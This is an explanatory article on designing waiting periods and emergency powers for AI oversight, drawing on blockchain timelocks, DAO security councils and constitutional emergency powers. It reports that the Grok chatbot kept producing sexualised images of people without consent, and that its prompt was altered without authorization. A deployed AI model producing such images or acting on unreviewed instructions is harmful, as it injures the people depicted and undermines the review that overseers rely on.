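# Waiting periods and emergency powers in AI oversight

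## What are delay and speed each for in AI oversight?

AI oversight is the rules, offices and procedures people use to control how companies build and deploy powerful AI systems. Some oversight decisions should take effect slowly, so that other people have time to notice and block a mistake or an abuse. Others have to take effect within minutes, because an AI system is already doing harm.

A *waiting period*, also called a cooling-off period, is a fixed time that must pass before a decision takes effect. It protects rules from haste and from people who want to change them unnoticed. An *emergency power* is authority to act at once, without the steps that ordinary decisions require. An *emergency channel* is the procedure for using that power and skipping the waiting period.

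### What people oversee, and who does it

Oversight begins with training, the long computation that produces an AI model. The company then decides whether to release the model to outsiders, and after that which customers get access, for which purposes and with which features. Many companies have a *safety framework*, published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before training or release can continue.

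A model's instructions need oversight too. A company describes its model's intended behavior in a *model specification*, which some companies call a constitution. It also places a much shorter text, the system prompt, ahead of every conversation with a chatbot. Retraining a model can take weeks, while someone with the right password can rewrite its system prompt in a minute.

Company staff make most of these decisions, and they also carry them out for any model that runs on the company's own computers. A board of directors can overrule them but has to convene first. Regulators and courts stand outside the company. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that most AI safety law so far deals with information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish their safety policies, and the European Union's Code of Practice adds more detailed reports,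 some of which go to the European AI Office, a regulator. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release, sometimes jointly with its British counterpart.

Knowing about a danger does not stop it, and governments sometimes order a stop. In June 2026, for example, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Winter and Bullock hope that no government will need to intervene dramatically at short notice, but they think nobody can rule it out because technology moves faster than law. They argue that a well-informed government could respond to an emergency with less drastic measures.

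### Changing a rule and stopping a system

A "decision" in AI oversight can mean changing a rule or stopping a system. Changing a rule alters what people or machines may do from then on, as when a company drops a test from its safety framework, edits a model's instructions, or gives a new person the authority to approve releases. Stopping a system halts something already running, such as a training run, a public chatbot, a single feature or one user's account.

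As a rough default, rule changes should be slow and stops should be fast, because the two go wrong in different ways. A mistaken stop does damage for as long as it lasts, since customers, possibly including a hospital or a power company, lose a service they depend on. But everyone can see that the service is down, and someone can usually switch it back on. A bad rule change may go unnoticed for months, and it can even remove the people who were entitled to reverse it. A week's delay usually does little harm when changing a rule, but much more when stopping a harmful system.

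Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, has had failures both from too little delay and from too little speed. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorized change to its prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The person bypassed xAI's review process, Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

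The opposite failure came the following winter, after reports that people were using Grok to make and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, a week after first contacting the company. By mid-October it had still not decided whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings, reported by Reuters, that Grok was still generating sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented.

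The procedure was slow because Ofcom has to let a company make its case, issue a provisional decision if it finds a breach, and hear the company's reply before making a final decision. In its February update, Ofcom defended these steps as the way to reach decisions that "stick", and warned that such investigations typically take months. The nearest thing to an emergency power was a court order making broadband providers block the whole site in Britain. The law sets a high bar for such an order, and Ofcom was wary of how routine use would affect freedom of expression. Ofcom also could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which in this case fell outside the Online Safety Act.

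X itself moved faster. By 15 January it said it had put measures in place to prevent the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The company under investigation was therefore the one best placed to act within days, and outsiders had to take its word while they checked. The investigation did bring one quick result on a side issue. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* records that X made immediate changes after the regulator raised concerns about unverified accounts reaching pornography.

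### Smart contracts, token-holder votes and multisigs

Much of the practical experience with delays and bypasses comes from blockchains. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in matching copies, so that no single owner can quietly rewrite it. A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain. It can hold money and pay it out, and it runs as written, even if its authors intended something else. People use smart contracts to build lending services, exchanges and currencies, which are usually called protocols.

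Somebody still has to be able to repair or improve the program. Often that is a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, whose members decide by *token-holder vote*. Tokens are digital units that carry voting rights, and members who hold more tokens generally get more votes, much as shareholders with more shares do. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) stress in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that the tokens trade publicly, so anyone can buy voting power anonymously. They cite Synthetify, where a user acquired enough votes to pass a proposal that sent the organization's treasury to that user.

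Even without an attacker, a vote open to thousands may rest with very few. Token holders commonly hand their votes to a delegate. When Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, examined 52 DAOs, the largest delegate held about 42% of the delegated voting power in the median case. They could work out the position on quorum, the minimum vote that makes a decision valid, for 38 DAOs, and in 24 of those the largest delegate could reach it alone. (Reaching a quorum does not by itself carry a proposal, and big delegates may well disagree with one another.)

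A *multisig* is an account that can be used only when a set number of its keyholders sign, such as 9 of 12. A thief who steals one key can't use the account, and the other keyholders can still use it if one key is lost. Protocols often give their emergency powers to a multisig because a dozen people can confer far faster than thousands can vote. For ordinary changes, many protocols use a *timelock*, a waiting period enforced by computer code before a decision can be carried out.

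The lending protocol Compound had a timelock that nobody could bypass. In September 2021 its token holders approved an upgrade called Proposal 62 by 729,781 votes to none, according to Compound's newsletter. A bug in the new code began paying some users far too many reward tokens. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said nobody had controls to stop the payments and any change would require a seven-day process, as The Block reported in *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Morris (2021), in *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*, put the mistaken payout at more than $90 million.

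Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* says the timelock is meant to keep anyone from forcing malicious code through. The timelock also delayed the fix for the leak. The case blurs the line between changing a rule and stopping a system, because the only way to stop the payments on Compound was to change the code. A first stop-gap proposal would have stopped them, but its proposer withdrew it after the vote because it would also have broken other companies' services that relied on claiming the tokens.

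### Why blockchains and constitutions are useful comparisons

Constitutions have faced the same problem for much longer. Ordinary lawmaking is deliberately slow and can be too slow for a war or an epidemic, so many constitutions let someone declare an emergency and act with extraordinary powers. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, compare these powers to emergency powers in blockchains. Their classic example is the Roman dictator, who received exceptional powers to remove a threat and restore the normal order as soon as possible. They also warn of emergencies that persist, as in Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948. Other legal provisions there may depend on the declaration, which gives the state a reason to keep renewing it.

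Blockchains have a shorter history but better records of when things happened. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and verified the details of 52 interventions. Where a fixed set of keyholders could act, the median time to containment was about 30 minutes. Councils with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and full votes took days to weeks. The figure for full votes is the weakest because it rests on five cases, some of which were efforts to recover money that someone else had already frozen. But better data would hardly close so wide a gap. If a fault destroyed a million dollars an hour, a half-hour response would cost $500,000 and a seven-day procedure would cost $168 million.

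AI oversight has no comparable record yet, which is the main reason to borrow from blockchains, but the comparison has limits. A smart contract enforces its own waiting period, whereas an AI company's promise to wait 30 days before weakening a safety rule holds only if staff keep it, or if a law or a technical lock makes them. Blockchain losses are also public and measured in dollars. It is much harder to measure the harm from a chatbot that produces sexual images of children, or to know when that harm has ended.

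### Every bypass is open to attackers too

An emergency channel is an obvious remedy for Compound's trouble. Beanstalk, a protocol that issued a digital currency, had an emergency function meant to let developers install repairs quickly. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), its safeguards were a 24-hour wait for each proposal and a requirement that holders of about two-thirds of the votes back it.

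In April 2022 an attacker met both conditions. The attacker submitted a malicious proposal, waited out the 24 hours, and then took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, which is a loan taken and repaid within a single transaction. In that transaction, the attacker used the money to buy roughly 80% of the voting power, pass the proposal and carry it out. Anyone could have read the proposal during the waiting period, but they could not have foreseen the votes, which did not exist until the last moment. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, estimates the damage at about $182 million.

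The central difficulty is that attackers can also use any route around a delay, because an emergency channel removes checks for whoever manages to use it. Elem and Talmon call this an additional "attack/abuse surface". They add that the power is a burden even if nobody uses it, because everyone who relies on the system must now trust the people holding the keys. In their model, they weigh this constant burden against the losses that a faster response would avoid. They concede that designers cannot estimate the burden with much confidence, so the comparison will rarely settle an argument.

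The harm an attacker can do depends heavily on what the channel permits. Beanstalk's channel could carry out any proposal, including one that moved the money. If the channel had allowed only a pause, the same attacker could have frozen the service and perhaps demanded a ransom, but could not have used the channel to empty the accounts.

The attacker may also be an insider. A chief executive or minister who legitimately holds an emergency power can declare a false emergency, or extend a real one after the danger has passed. Replacing their judgement with an automatic trigger removes that temptation, but somebody may find a way to set the trigger off deliberately. Elem and Talmon cite the risk of malicious triggering as one reason MakerDAO, a large lending protocol, found its emergency shutdown mechanism hard to maintain and eventually retired it.

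Designers also can't give up emergency powers and rely on delay alone. Madhwal and colleagues observe that a timelock only postpones a bad decision unless somebody notices the problem in time and has the authority to cancel. Compound's token holders had a waiting period before Proposal 62 took effect, but the upgrade still went live with a bug. If someone had spotted the bug on the last day, a new vote would have come too late, and only a person or group able to act immediately could have blocked the upgrade.

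## When is a waiting period worth its cost?

A waiting period is valuable because people may use the time to calm down, find a mistake in the plan, organise against it, or leave before it takes effect.

### What people can do with the time

The most familiar reason for making people wait is to let them calm down. The social theorist Jon Elster wrote in *Explaining Social Behavior* that emotions "tend to have a short half-life", so any obstacle to acting at once could help. Public authorities count on this when they require a wait before certain important decisions. Elster noticed that people rarely impose such delays on themselves, and thought they might lack the technology to do so. A timelock provides it, at least for a group whose decisions run through a smart contract.

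Hot temper is probably not the main danger in AI oversight, though. Suppose a company wants to drop a safety test because a rival is about to release a better model. It will probably still want to drop the test next week, because the competition will still be there. A wait helps in that case only if somebody uses it to learn something. Fagan and Khan, who study the timing of laws, summarise a model by Parisi and colleagues in which lawmakers hold a rule back to the extent that the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is rising, its short-term benefits are small, and the expense of making it cannot be recovered. In other words, waiting is worthwhile when the people who wait will soon know more and will lose little in the meantime. A 30-day wait before a company changes its release rules makes sense if outside testers will report on day 20, but is harder to justify if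 nobody is testing anything.

In the postscript to a letter to James Madison of 20 December 1787, Thomas Jefferson called the instability of American laws "an immense evil" and proposed a similar delay for every law. A year would pass between writing out a bill in its final form and passing it. Legislators would then vote on it without changing a word, so critics would have a fixed text to check. A bill could pass sooner if two thirds of both houses agreed, instead of a bare majority. This early emergency channel, like Beanstalk's, would have required more consent than the ordinary route, whereas a multisig requires much less. Jefferson's version is harder for a small group to abuse, but it would be useless in an emergency in the middle of the night.

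Time to organise matters most when the people deciding have different interests from the people they are supposed to serve, which economists call an agency problem. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that rules about the timing of legislation reduce agency problems, and should, both within a legislature and between the legislature and the public. They argue that these rules also ease "deliberative pathologies", or ways groups reason badly together. An AI company's management is in a similar position to a legislature when it rewrites its safety framework. The public bears much of the risk, and without notice it learns of a change only once the new version is in force.

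But a delay can also help a bad rule pass. Gersen and Posner point out that timing determines who benefits from a law and who is burdened by it. Fagan's *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* discusses a suggestion by Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal that lawmakers who would reject a difficult reform if it took effect immediately may accept one that takes effect later. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal meant this as a way to overcome gridlock, but a board could use the same delay to remove a safeguard and leave its successors to deal with the consequences.

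A waiting period can give people who can't stop a change time to leave. A depositor who dislikes an approved upgrade can withdraw money from a protocol before the timelock ends, and a business can move to another AI supplier if it gets enough notice. The option to leave protects customers more than other people. Someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake may never have used the chatbot that made it, in which case they can't protect themselves by leaving.

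### Someone has to watch, and someone has to be able to cancel

Elster uses *precommitment* to mean a restriction that people place on their own later choices, and his standard example comes from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he ordered while the song lasted. The rope would have achieved little if the crew had been willing to untie it. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes the philosopher Spinoza's observation that the crew carried out the original command by refusing the later ones, "in spite of all his orders and threats".

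Krzysztof Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story this is easy, because Ulysses warned them about the song in advance. It is harder in a company, where a chief executive who adopts a 30-day wait in January and wants to skip it in June may be giving in to pressure or may have learned of a real danger. Someone else has to judge which it is.

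Elster came to doubt that constitutions work like Ulysses's rope. In the preface to his book, he recalls a criticism from his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, that politicians never try to tie their own hands, only other people's. Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. A founder who writes a waiting period into a company's rules may likewise be trying mostly to bind future managers and investors. This isn't an objection to the rule, but the people bound by it may never have agreed with it and will look for a way out.

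A waiting period prevents a bad change only if the decider reconsiders or other people stop it. The chance that others stop it is the chance that somebody notices in time multiplied by the chance that somebody can then cancel it. If watchers spot 90% of bad changes but can cancel only 10% of those, they stop 9% of all bad changes. A longer wait may help watchers spot more of them, but it doesn't give anyone new authority to cancel.

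In many DAOs, the authority to cancel a decision is not very independent. Madhwal and colleagues found that the ten largest delegates controlled about 98% of delegated voting power in the median case. If cancelling a decision takes another vote, it is largely up to the same people who passed it. Anyone can read the proposal during the timelock and easily see from the public record who holds the votes, but this doesn't give them a veto.

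It is best to decide who may cancel a waiting period before anyone needs to. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, observed that new constitutions almost always follow a crisis, so people often write rules against hasty decisions in a hurry. Sweden was an exception. It spent almost two decades preparing its 1974 constitution, under what Elster calls entirely undramatic circumstances.

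### What handgun laws show about waiting

American states have adopted and dropped waiting periods for handguns at different times, which lets researchers measure the effect of a compulsory delay. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, collected every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. The typical wait was two to seven days. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in other states. They also adjusted for poverty, income, alcohol consumption, age and several other influences on violence.

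Gun homicides fell by about 17% with a waiting period, or about 36 deaths a year in an average state. Gun suicides fell by 7–11%, but that result disappeared in a model with a separate long-term trend for each state. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, so would-be killers did not seem to be switching weapons.

A state that chooses to adopt a waiting period may also be changing in other ways. The study's best evidence therefore comes from a federal law, the Brady Act, which imposed a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998. The law created a new wait in only 19 states, because the others already had one or could check buyers' backgrounds almost instantly. The drop in gun homicides was again 17%. The Brady Act also required background checks, but some states had checks without a wait, so Luca and colleagues could try to estimate the two effects separately.

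Later work has made the homicide result look less secure. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, published in 2024, estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after each took effect. For waiting periods, it estimated a 1% fall in gun homicides, with a 95% interval from a 13% fall to a 14% rise. That interval excludes the earlier estimate of a 17% fall.

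*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) adds support for the suicide result. It used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found that waiting periods cut gun suicides by 12%, with larger effects for longer waits. But when states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5% and suicides by other means rose by 12.6%. Repealing a gun law can't easily explain the larger rise in suicides by other means, so something else was probably changing in those states too.

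Even a secure result about gun buyers would be weak evidence about institutions. A handgun waiting period can work by letting one person's impulse pass, without anyone watching or cancelling anything. A change to an AI company's rules has usually already gone through several people and at least one meeting, so it is less likely to come from a burst of anger. Someone deliberately attacking the rules can plan around the wait, as Beanstalk's attacker did by sitting out the 24 hours. Researchers can also count thousands of gun deaths, whereas only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, and each rewrites its safety framework only occasionally.

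### Putting a price on the emergency channel

An emergency channel reduces the harm done while everyone waits, but it has costs of its own. Elem and Talmon put both into one formula:

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σ Pr[h] · (Time(m) · DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m))

Here m is one possible arrangement, such as a 9-of-12 multisig that can pause a whole protocol, and h is one kind of event, such as a theft through a bug. Σ means adding up the values of the expression after it for every kind of event. The designer aims to choose the arrangement with the lowest total.

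CentralizationCost is the standing cost of having the power. Elem and Talmon estimate it as the market value of the protocol's tokens, times a discount for the loss of trust, times one minus a score for how favourably people write about such interventions online. The score runs from −1 to 1, and across 271 posts it averaged 0.028, which would lower the standing cost by about 3%. A perfect score would reduce the cost to zero, which can't be right, because a council's popularity doesn't make its keys harder to steal.

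Inside the brackets, Time is how long the arrangement takes to contain an event and DamageRate is the loss per unit of time until then, so their product is the damage done before containment. BlastRate is the collateral disruption, meaning the harm a pause does to people uninvolved in the incident. Although it is called a rate, it is a fixed amount that doesn't depend on how long the pause lasts. Elem and Talmon argue that stretching a pause from one hour to three does not triple the disruption. That may be true for a trading service, but a hospital that relies on an AI system would be disrupted more by a three-day pause than by a one-hour pause. Pr[h] is the probability of each kind of event, so rare events count for less.

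The formula as printed has a small mistake. Designers may include "no incident" as a kind of event, with a damage rate of zero, but the disruption charge depends only on the arrangement, so it applies even when there is no incident and nobody has paused anything. If an incident has a 10% chance and a pause would cause 5 units of disruption, the expected disruption should be 0.5 units, but the formula gives 5. Setting the charge to zero when there is no incident fixes this.

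The formula also has no term for misuse, so any allowance for misuse has to be included in the standing cost. This obscures the difference between a council that can only pause the system and one that can also rewrite it.

### The break-even point

Misuse is easy to include in the calculation. In this example, a system has a slow ordinary procedure, and the question is whether it should also have an emergency channel. The symbols below cover one year, and the values are invented for illustration.

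| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance of a harmful incident | 0.1 |
| D | damage per hour until containment | 2 |
| T_slow | hours to containment by the ordinary procedure | 72 |
| T_fast | hours to containment through the emergency channel | 1 |
| C | standing cost of the channel, leaving out misuse | 3 |
| q | chance that somebody misuses the channel | to be found |
| A | loss if somebody does | 200 |

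Without the channel, the expected loss is p · D · T_slow. With it, the expected loss from incidents falls to p · D · T_fast, but the system also bears C and the expected loss from misuse, q · A. Collateral disruption drops out of the comparison if both routes end in the same kind of stop. The channel is therefore worth having when

p · D · (T_slow − T_fast) > C + q · A

With the invented numbers, the left side is 0.1 × 2 × 71 = 14.2. Subtracting the standing cost of 3 leaves 11.2, and dividing by 200 gives 0.056. The channel is worth having as long as the yearly chance of misuse is below 5.6%, or about one misuse every 18 years.

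The result depends on what the channel can do and how long the ordinary procedure takes. If the channel can only pause things, so that misuse causes a loss of 20 instead of 200, the break-even chance rises to 56%. If the ordinary procedure takes 12 hours instead of 72, the channel saves only 2.2, less than its standing cost, so it isn't worth having even if nobody ever misuses it. Improving the ordinary procedure is sometimes a better investment than adding a channel.

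Making an already fast response faster is worth little here. Suppose that giving the key to one person instead of a group would cut the response time from an hour to six minutes. That would save another 0.18 a year. The change would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of misuse by more than 0.09 percentage points, and sole control could easily do that.

### False alarms, patient attackers and growing damage

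So far the example assumes that people use the channel only when something is wrong or when they mean harm, but they will also make honest mistakes. If there are two false alarms a year and each causes disruption worth 3, they add 6 to the harm the channel does, and the break-even chance of misuse drops from 5.6% to 2.6%. Mistakes are more likely when people must decide within minutes, because they have less evidence.

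Attackers cause a deeper problem because they choose when to strike. An attacker who waits for a holiday, when gathering enough keyholders takes 12 hours, lowers the break-even chance to 4.5%. Attackers may also wait until an emergency power has lapsed. In the November 2025 attack on the exchange protocol Balancer, the team could not pause older pools because their pause windows had expired. The chance of misuse will also rise with what attackers can gain. They will put more effort into a channel that can move money or replace a model's rules than into one that can only pause, so A and q tend to rise together.

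Some attacks are over before anyone can respond. A flash-loan attack happens within a single block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain adds at one time. Elem and Talmon recommend the fastest emergency groups for protocols exposed to these attacks, but by their figures those groups typically need half an hour. If the attacker takes everything in one block, both routes are too late to contain the damage, and the left side of the inequality is zero. An automatic check before each transaction could help, and Elem and Talmon describe one that rejects any transaction that would break a preset rule. A group with a pause button could still prevent a second attack.

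Damage may also speed up. Suppose it grows with the square of time, so that waiting twice as long means four times the loss. The effect on the example depends on which number the designer knows. If the designer knows that the first hour's loss is 2, the total after 72 hours is 10,368 instead of 144, and the channel would be worth having even if misuse were certain. If the designer knows that the total after 72 hours is 144, the break-even chance rises only from 5.6% to 5.7%. A channel that took 12 hours would then be nearly as good as one that took an hour, with a break-even chance of 5.5%, because so little of the damage comes early. The longer time would let its keyholders check the evidence and consult somebody outside.

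Estimates of D are also unreliable because a few incidents cause most of the losses. Elem and Talmon thought an emergency power might have helped in 601 blockchain incidents, and fewer than 50 of those account for about 80% of the losses. A few years without a very large incident will therefore make the average look far too low. The same is probably true of A, for which records are even sparser.

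AI incidents are likely to differ in the same way. If a thief copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), most of the loss has happened by the time the copying ends, and shutting the model down an hour later recovers nothing. A trick that gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions may start with one user and spread to thousands over several days. In that case, a company could take a few hours to confirm the problem and still prevent most of the harm.

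## How do timelocks and emergency bypasses work in smart contracts?

The code of a blockchain project's timelock and emergency channel is public, so anyone can check who is allowed to do what, and how soon. Many projects adapt the timelock published by OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts and publishes free, standard code for them, but Compound wrote its own.

### One proposal from vote to execution

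The table shows the steps in Compound's procedure for proposals, which it used until early 2025. The faulty Proposal 62 went through a version of this procedure. COMP is Compound's voting token.

| Day | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Submit the proposal | Anyone to whom holders have delegated 25,000 COMP |
| 2 | Review ends, the contract records voting weights, voting opens | Happens by itself |
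| 5 | Voting closes; passing takes a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour | Happens by itself |
| 5 | Queue the proposal in the timelock | Anyone |
| 7 | Execute it | Anyone |
| Any time before execution | Cancel it | The proposer, or anyone if the proposer's votes fall below the threshold |

The contract records voting weights when voting opens, so tokens borrowed later add no voting weight. The flash loan attack on Beanstalk would have failed against this contract.

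The timelock is a separate contract with authority over all of Compound's other contracts, so every approved change has to pass through it. A queued change expires if it isn't executed within 14 days after the delay ends, according to cursedid0l's blog post *Compound v2 proposal execution and timelock*. Without a limit, anyone could execute an old approved change long after circumstances had changed.

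In its audit of the timelock, OpenZeppelin (2019) described the old arrangement as "instant, forced" and the new one as "time-delayed, opt-out". Users got at least two days' notice and could opt out by withdrawing.

### Who can propose, execute and cancel

OpenZeppelin's *Governance* describes the separate roles in OpenZeppelin's own timelock. A *proposer* schedules an operation, meaning the exact instructions to carry out, and this starts the waiting period. Once the period ends, an *executor* runs the operation. A *canceller* can remove the operation at any time before it runs. A proposer may schedule a cancelled operation again, but the waiting period starts over.

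The timelock identifies each operation by a hash, a code computed from its contents. If an executor alters the instructions, the hash no longer matches and the timelock rejects them. (The hash doesn't cover other programs that the instructions call, and those may still change.) Executors therefore have little room for abuse, and many projects let anyone execute operations. Letting anyone do so also prevents an executor from blocking an approved decision by doing nothing.

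Cancelling is riskier because OpenZeppelin's standard setup makes every proposer a canceller as well. The company warns of a "proposer fight", in which one proposer cancels the others' operations, including an operation to remove that proposer. A thief with one proposer's key could block every operation this way.

A timelock can also give people too little power to cancel actions. Compound runs on several networks, and decisions about some of them wait in a second timelock after leaving the first. OpenZeppelin (2023) objected that nobody could directly cancel an action in the second timelock, while any user could execute it once it was ready. Compound's team replied that this was by design, since people can cancel during the first wait. Somebody who spotted a problem during the second wait would have time to withdraw money but no quick way to stop the change.

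### Shortening the delay takes as long as the delay

A timelock would be useless if someone could immediately set the delay to zero. In OpenZeppelin's timelock, only the contract itself can change the delay, so a proposer has to schedule the change like any other operation and wait out the existing delay.

Suppose the delay is seven days and attackers control the vote. On day 0 they schedule a change that cuts the delay to zero. On day 7 the change takes effect, and they can schedule a theft and carry it out immediately. This saves them no time, because they could have scheduled the theft on day 0. But it may make the attack harder to notice, since a proposal to shorten the delay looks like routine maintenance. Anyone watching the queue should treat such a proposal as seriously as the worst action it would allow.

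Compound's timelock also restricts the delay to between 2 and 30 days, according to cursedid0l, so even a unanimous vote can't bring it below two. But ScopeLift's *Compound Governor Contracts Upgrade* (2025) replaced the voting contract, and token holders can now set the earlier review and voting periods to any length. In principle, they could cut the whole procedure from a week to little more than two days.

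OpenZeppelin lets a project appoint an administrator who can assign roles without delay during setup, and tells projects to give up that account afterwards. An administrator who stays on can't execute an operation early, but could immediately remove everyone who can cancel one. An AI company would have the same problem if it built a timelock for its chatbot's system prompt. The publishing software could hold each new prompt for 24 hours, but an engineer with permission to edit that software could remove the restriction unless those edits also had to wait.

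### Compound's guardians

A *stop-only power* can pause or cancel something but cannot change rules or start anything new. Compound's Pause Guardian, a multisig, could switch off deposits, loans, transfers and the forced sale of a borrower's collateral, but it could not switch them back on. It could never stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing. It also had no power to pause reward token payouts, so it couldn't stop the leak in 2021.

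According to Compound, the guardian in the newer Compound III can also pause withdrawals. This might stop a thief from emptying the protocol, but it may also prevent honest users from leaving, which the delay was mainly meant to allow.

OpenZeppelin (2020) found that an early guardian of Compound's votes could cancel any proposal and install a new administrator for the timelock without a vote. The current guardian, introduced by Compound's *Add Proposal Guardian to Governor Bravo* (2024), can only cancel a proposal before its execution, which requires four of eight trusted community members to agree.

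OpenZeppelin's auditors noticed that this guardian could veto its own replacement. They advised limiting each term in the code, for example to six months. The developers agreed this was reasonable but left it out because they were in a hurry. Token holders were instead to vote to limit the first term to six months.

The guardian's later terms were longer. One six-month term expired on 11 September 2025 before anyone had replaced it. Three days later, Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) proposed a 12-month term. Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) then proposed an end date of 28 February 2030, four years away, to make the guardian's availability more predictable. Token holders approved both. Anyone who stole four of the eight keys could now block every proposal for years, including any to remove the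 guardian.

### What happened when the ENS council's term ended

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) lets people use readable names ending in .eth instead of long account numbers. By 2024, buying enough votes to take its DAO's treasury would have cost less than the treasury was worth. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP 5.13] [Executable] Security Council*, estimated that an attacker could get back up to three times what they spent. He proposed a *security council*, a small named group with emergency powers, and token holders approved it that July. Any four of its eight members could cancel a proposal during the two-day timelock.

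In ENS's timelock, the same role carried the power to propose and the power to cancel. To let the council only cancel, the designers gave this role to a small contract between the council and the timelock, which could use it only for cancelling. Someone who stole the council's keys still couldn't schedule a theft, but they could cancel everything, including their own removal. The designers therefore included a function that anyone could call after two years to take the role away from the contract. This call doesn't pass through the timelock, so the council can't cancel it.

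The council seems to have been fast enough for its job. netto.eth reported in *Security Council* that four members signed a test transaction within 16 hours in March 2025 and within two hours in January 2026. The tests were easy because the transactions were empty and nobody had to decide whether a proposal was malicious.

That question came up just before the term ended on 24 July 2026. ENS Labs, the company that develops the service, wanted to move the DAO's money under a foundation's control. A council member, Brantly Millegan, called this "treasury capture" and said he would prepare a veto, according to The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal*. In the forum thread on ENS DAO's *[6.45] Renewal of the Security Council*, some delegates replied that a policy disagreement was not an attack. Others thought the council existed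 to tell the two apart. The code could not settle the dispute because it restricts what the council can do, whatever the council's reasons.

The renewal failed. ENS DAO's *[6.48][Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026) records 1.14 million votes for and 3.86 million against. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* estimates that ENS co-founder Nick Johnson, who voted against, held about 3.26 million votes. He said he supported renewing the council, but not with those members. Without his votes, the renewal would have passed by 1.14 million to about 0.6 million.

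One participant in the thread had complained that the council was useless against a majority token holder, who could eject it. This was wrong during the term, since the council could have cancelled its own removal, but it became right when the term was about to run out. An expiry date protects the DAO from a captured council, though it also lets whoever controls the vote get rid of an uncooperative council when its term ends.

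ENS Labs' chief operating officer drafted rules for a successor within hours. katherine.eth, in *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, explained that five of eight members would now have to agree to a cancellation, and that the DAO could remove members who acted outside their mandate. The new mandate lists grounds for cancelling, such as votes obtained by fraud or with a flash loan. A proposal cannot be cancelled just for being controversial or unpopular, according to ENS (2026). Johnson won one of the seats.

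Token holders approved the new council by 20 July, four days before the old one's authority was due to expire. The deadline left little time for scrutiny. Johnson posted the final proposal and opened the vote on the same day. A delegate complained in the thread on ENS DAO's *[Executable] Establishing a new Security Council* that even 12 hours' notice would have been nice. Johnson answered that the proposal only carried out what delegates had already approved, and that the DAO would be unprotected if it came too late.

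The new term runs to 16 July 2028, and the new contract allows only a DAO vote to extend it. The first contract had no way to extend the term, as avsa.eth, in *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, explained, so keeping the council meant deploying a new contract.

The old council keeps its power after 24 July until somebody calls the function to end it, and it is unclear whether anybody has. If nobody has, four members of the old council can still cancel a proposal, while the new council needs five.

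According to ENS, a revised treasury plan that has since passed makes payments from the DAO's endowment wait nine days and gives the new council the additional power to cancel any that fall outside the foundation's mandate.

### ZKsync's freezes and emergency upgrades

A council that can only stop things can't repair a bug. ZKsync, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there, gives its council a part in repairs too, but demands more signatures for them. ZK Nation's *Schedule 3* sets these requirements:

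| Action | Signatures | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Soft freeze | 3 from the security council | 12 hours |
| Hard freeze | 9 from the security council | 7 days |
| Ending a freeze early | 9 from the security council | – |
| Emergency upgrade | 9 from the council, 5 guardians and 3 from the ZKsync Foundation | Until someone changes the code again |

Three people can therefore freeze the network to give everyone time to find out what is wrong, and if they are mistaken, it is back after 12 hours. After one soft and one hard freeze, the council can't start another until an emergency upgrade has passed, so on its own it can keep the network frozen for about seven and a half days at most.

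An emergency upgrade needs no vote by token holders. It can also start a new freeze or replace council members, so the limits on freezing hold only if at least one of the three groups refuses to approve an abusive upgrade. The groups' independence matters more than the total of 17 signatures. The governance lead of the ZKsync Association chose the first council, and members serve until someone removes or replaces them.

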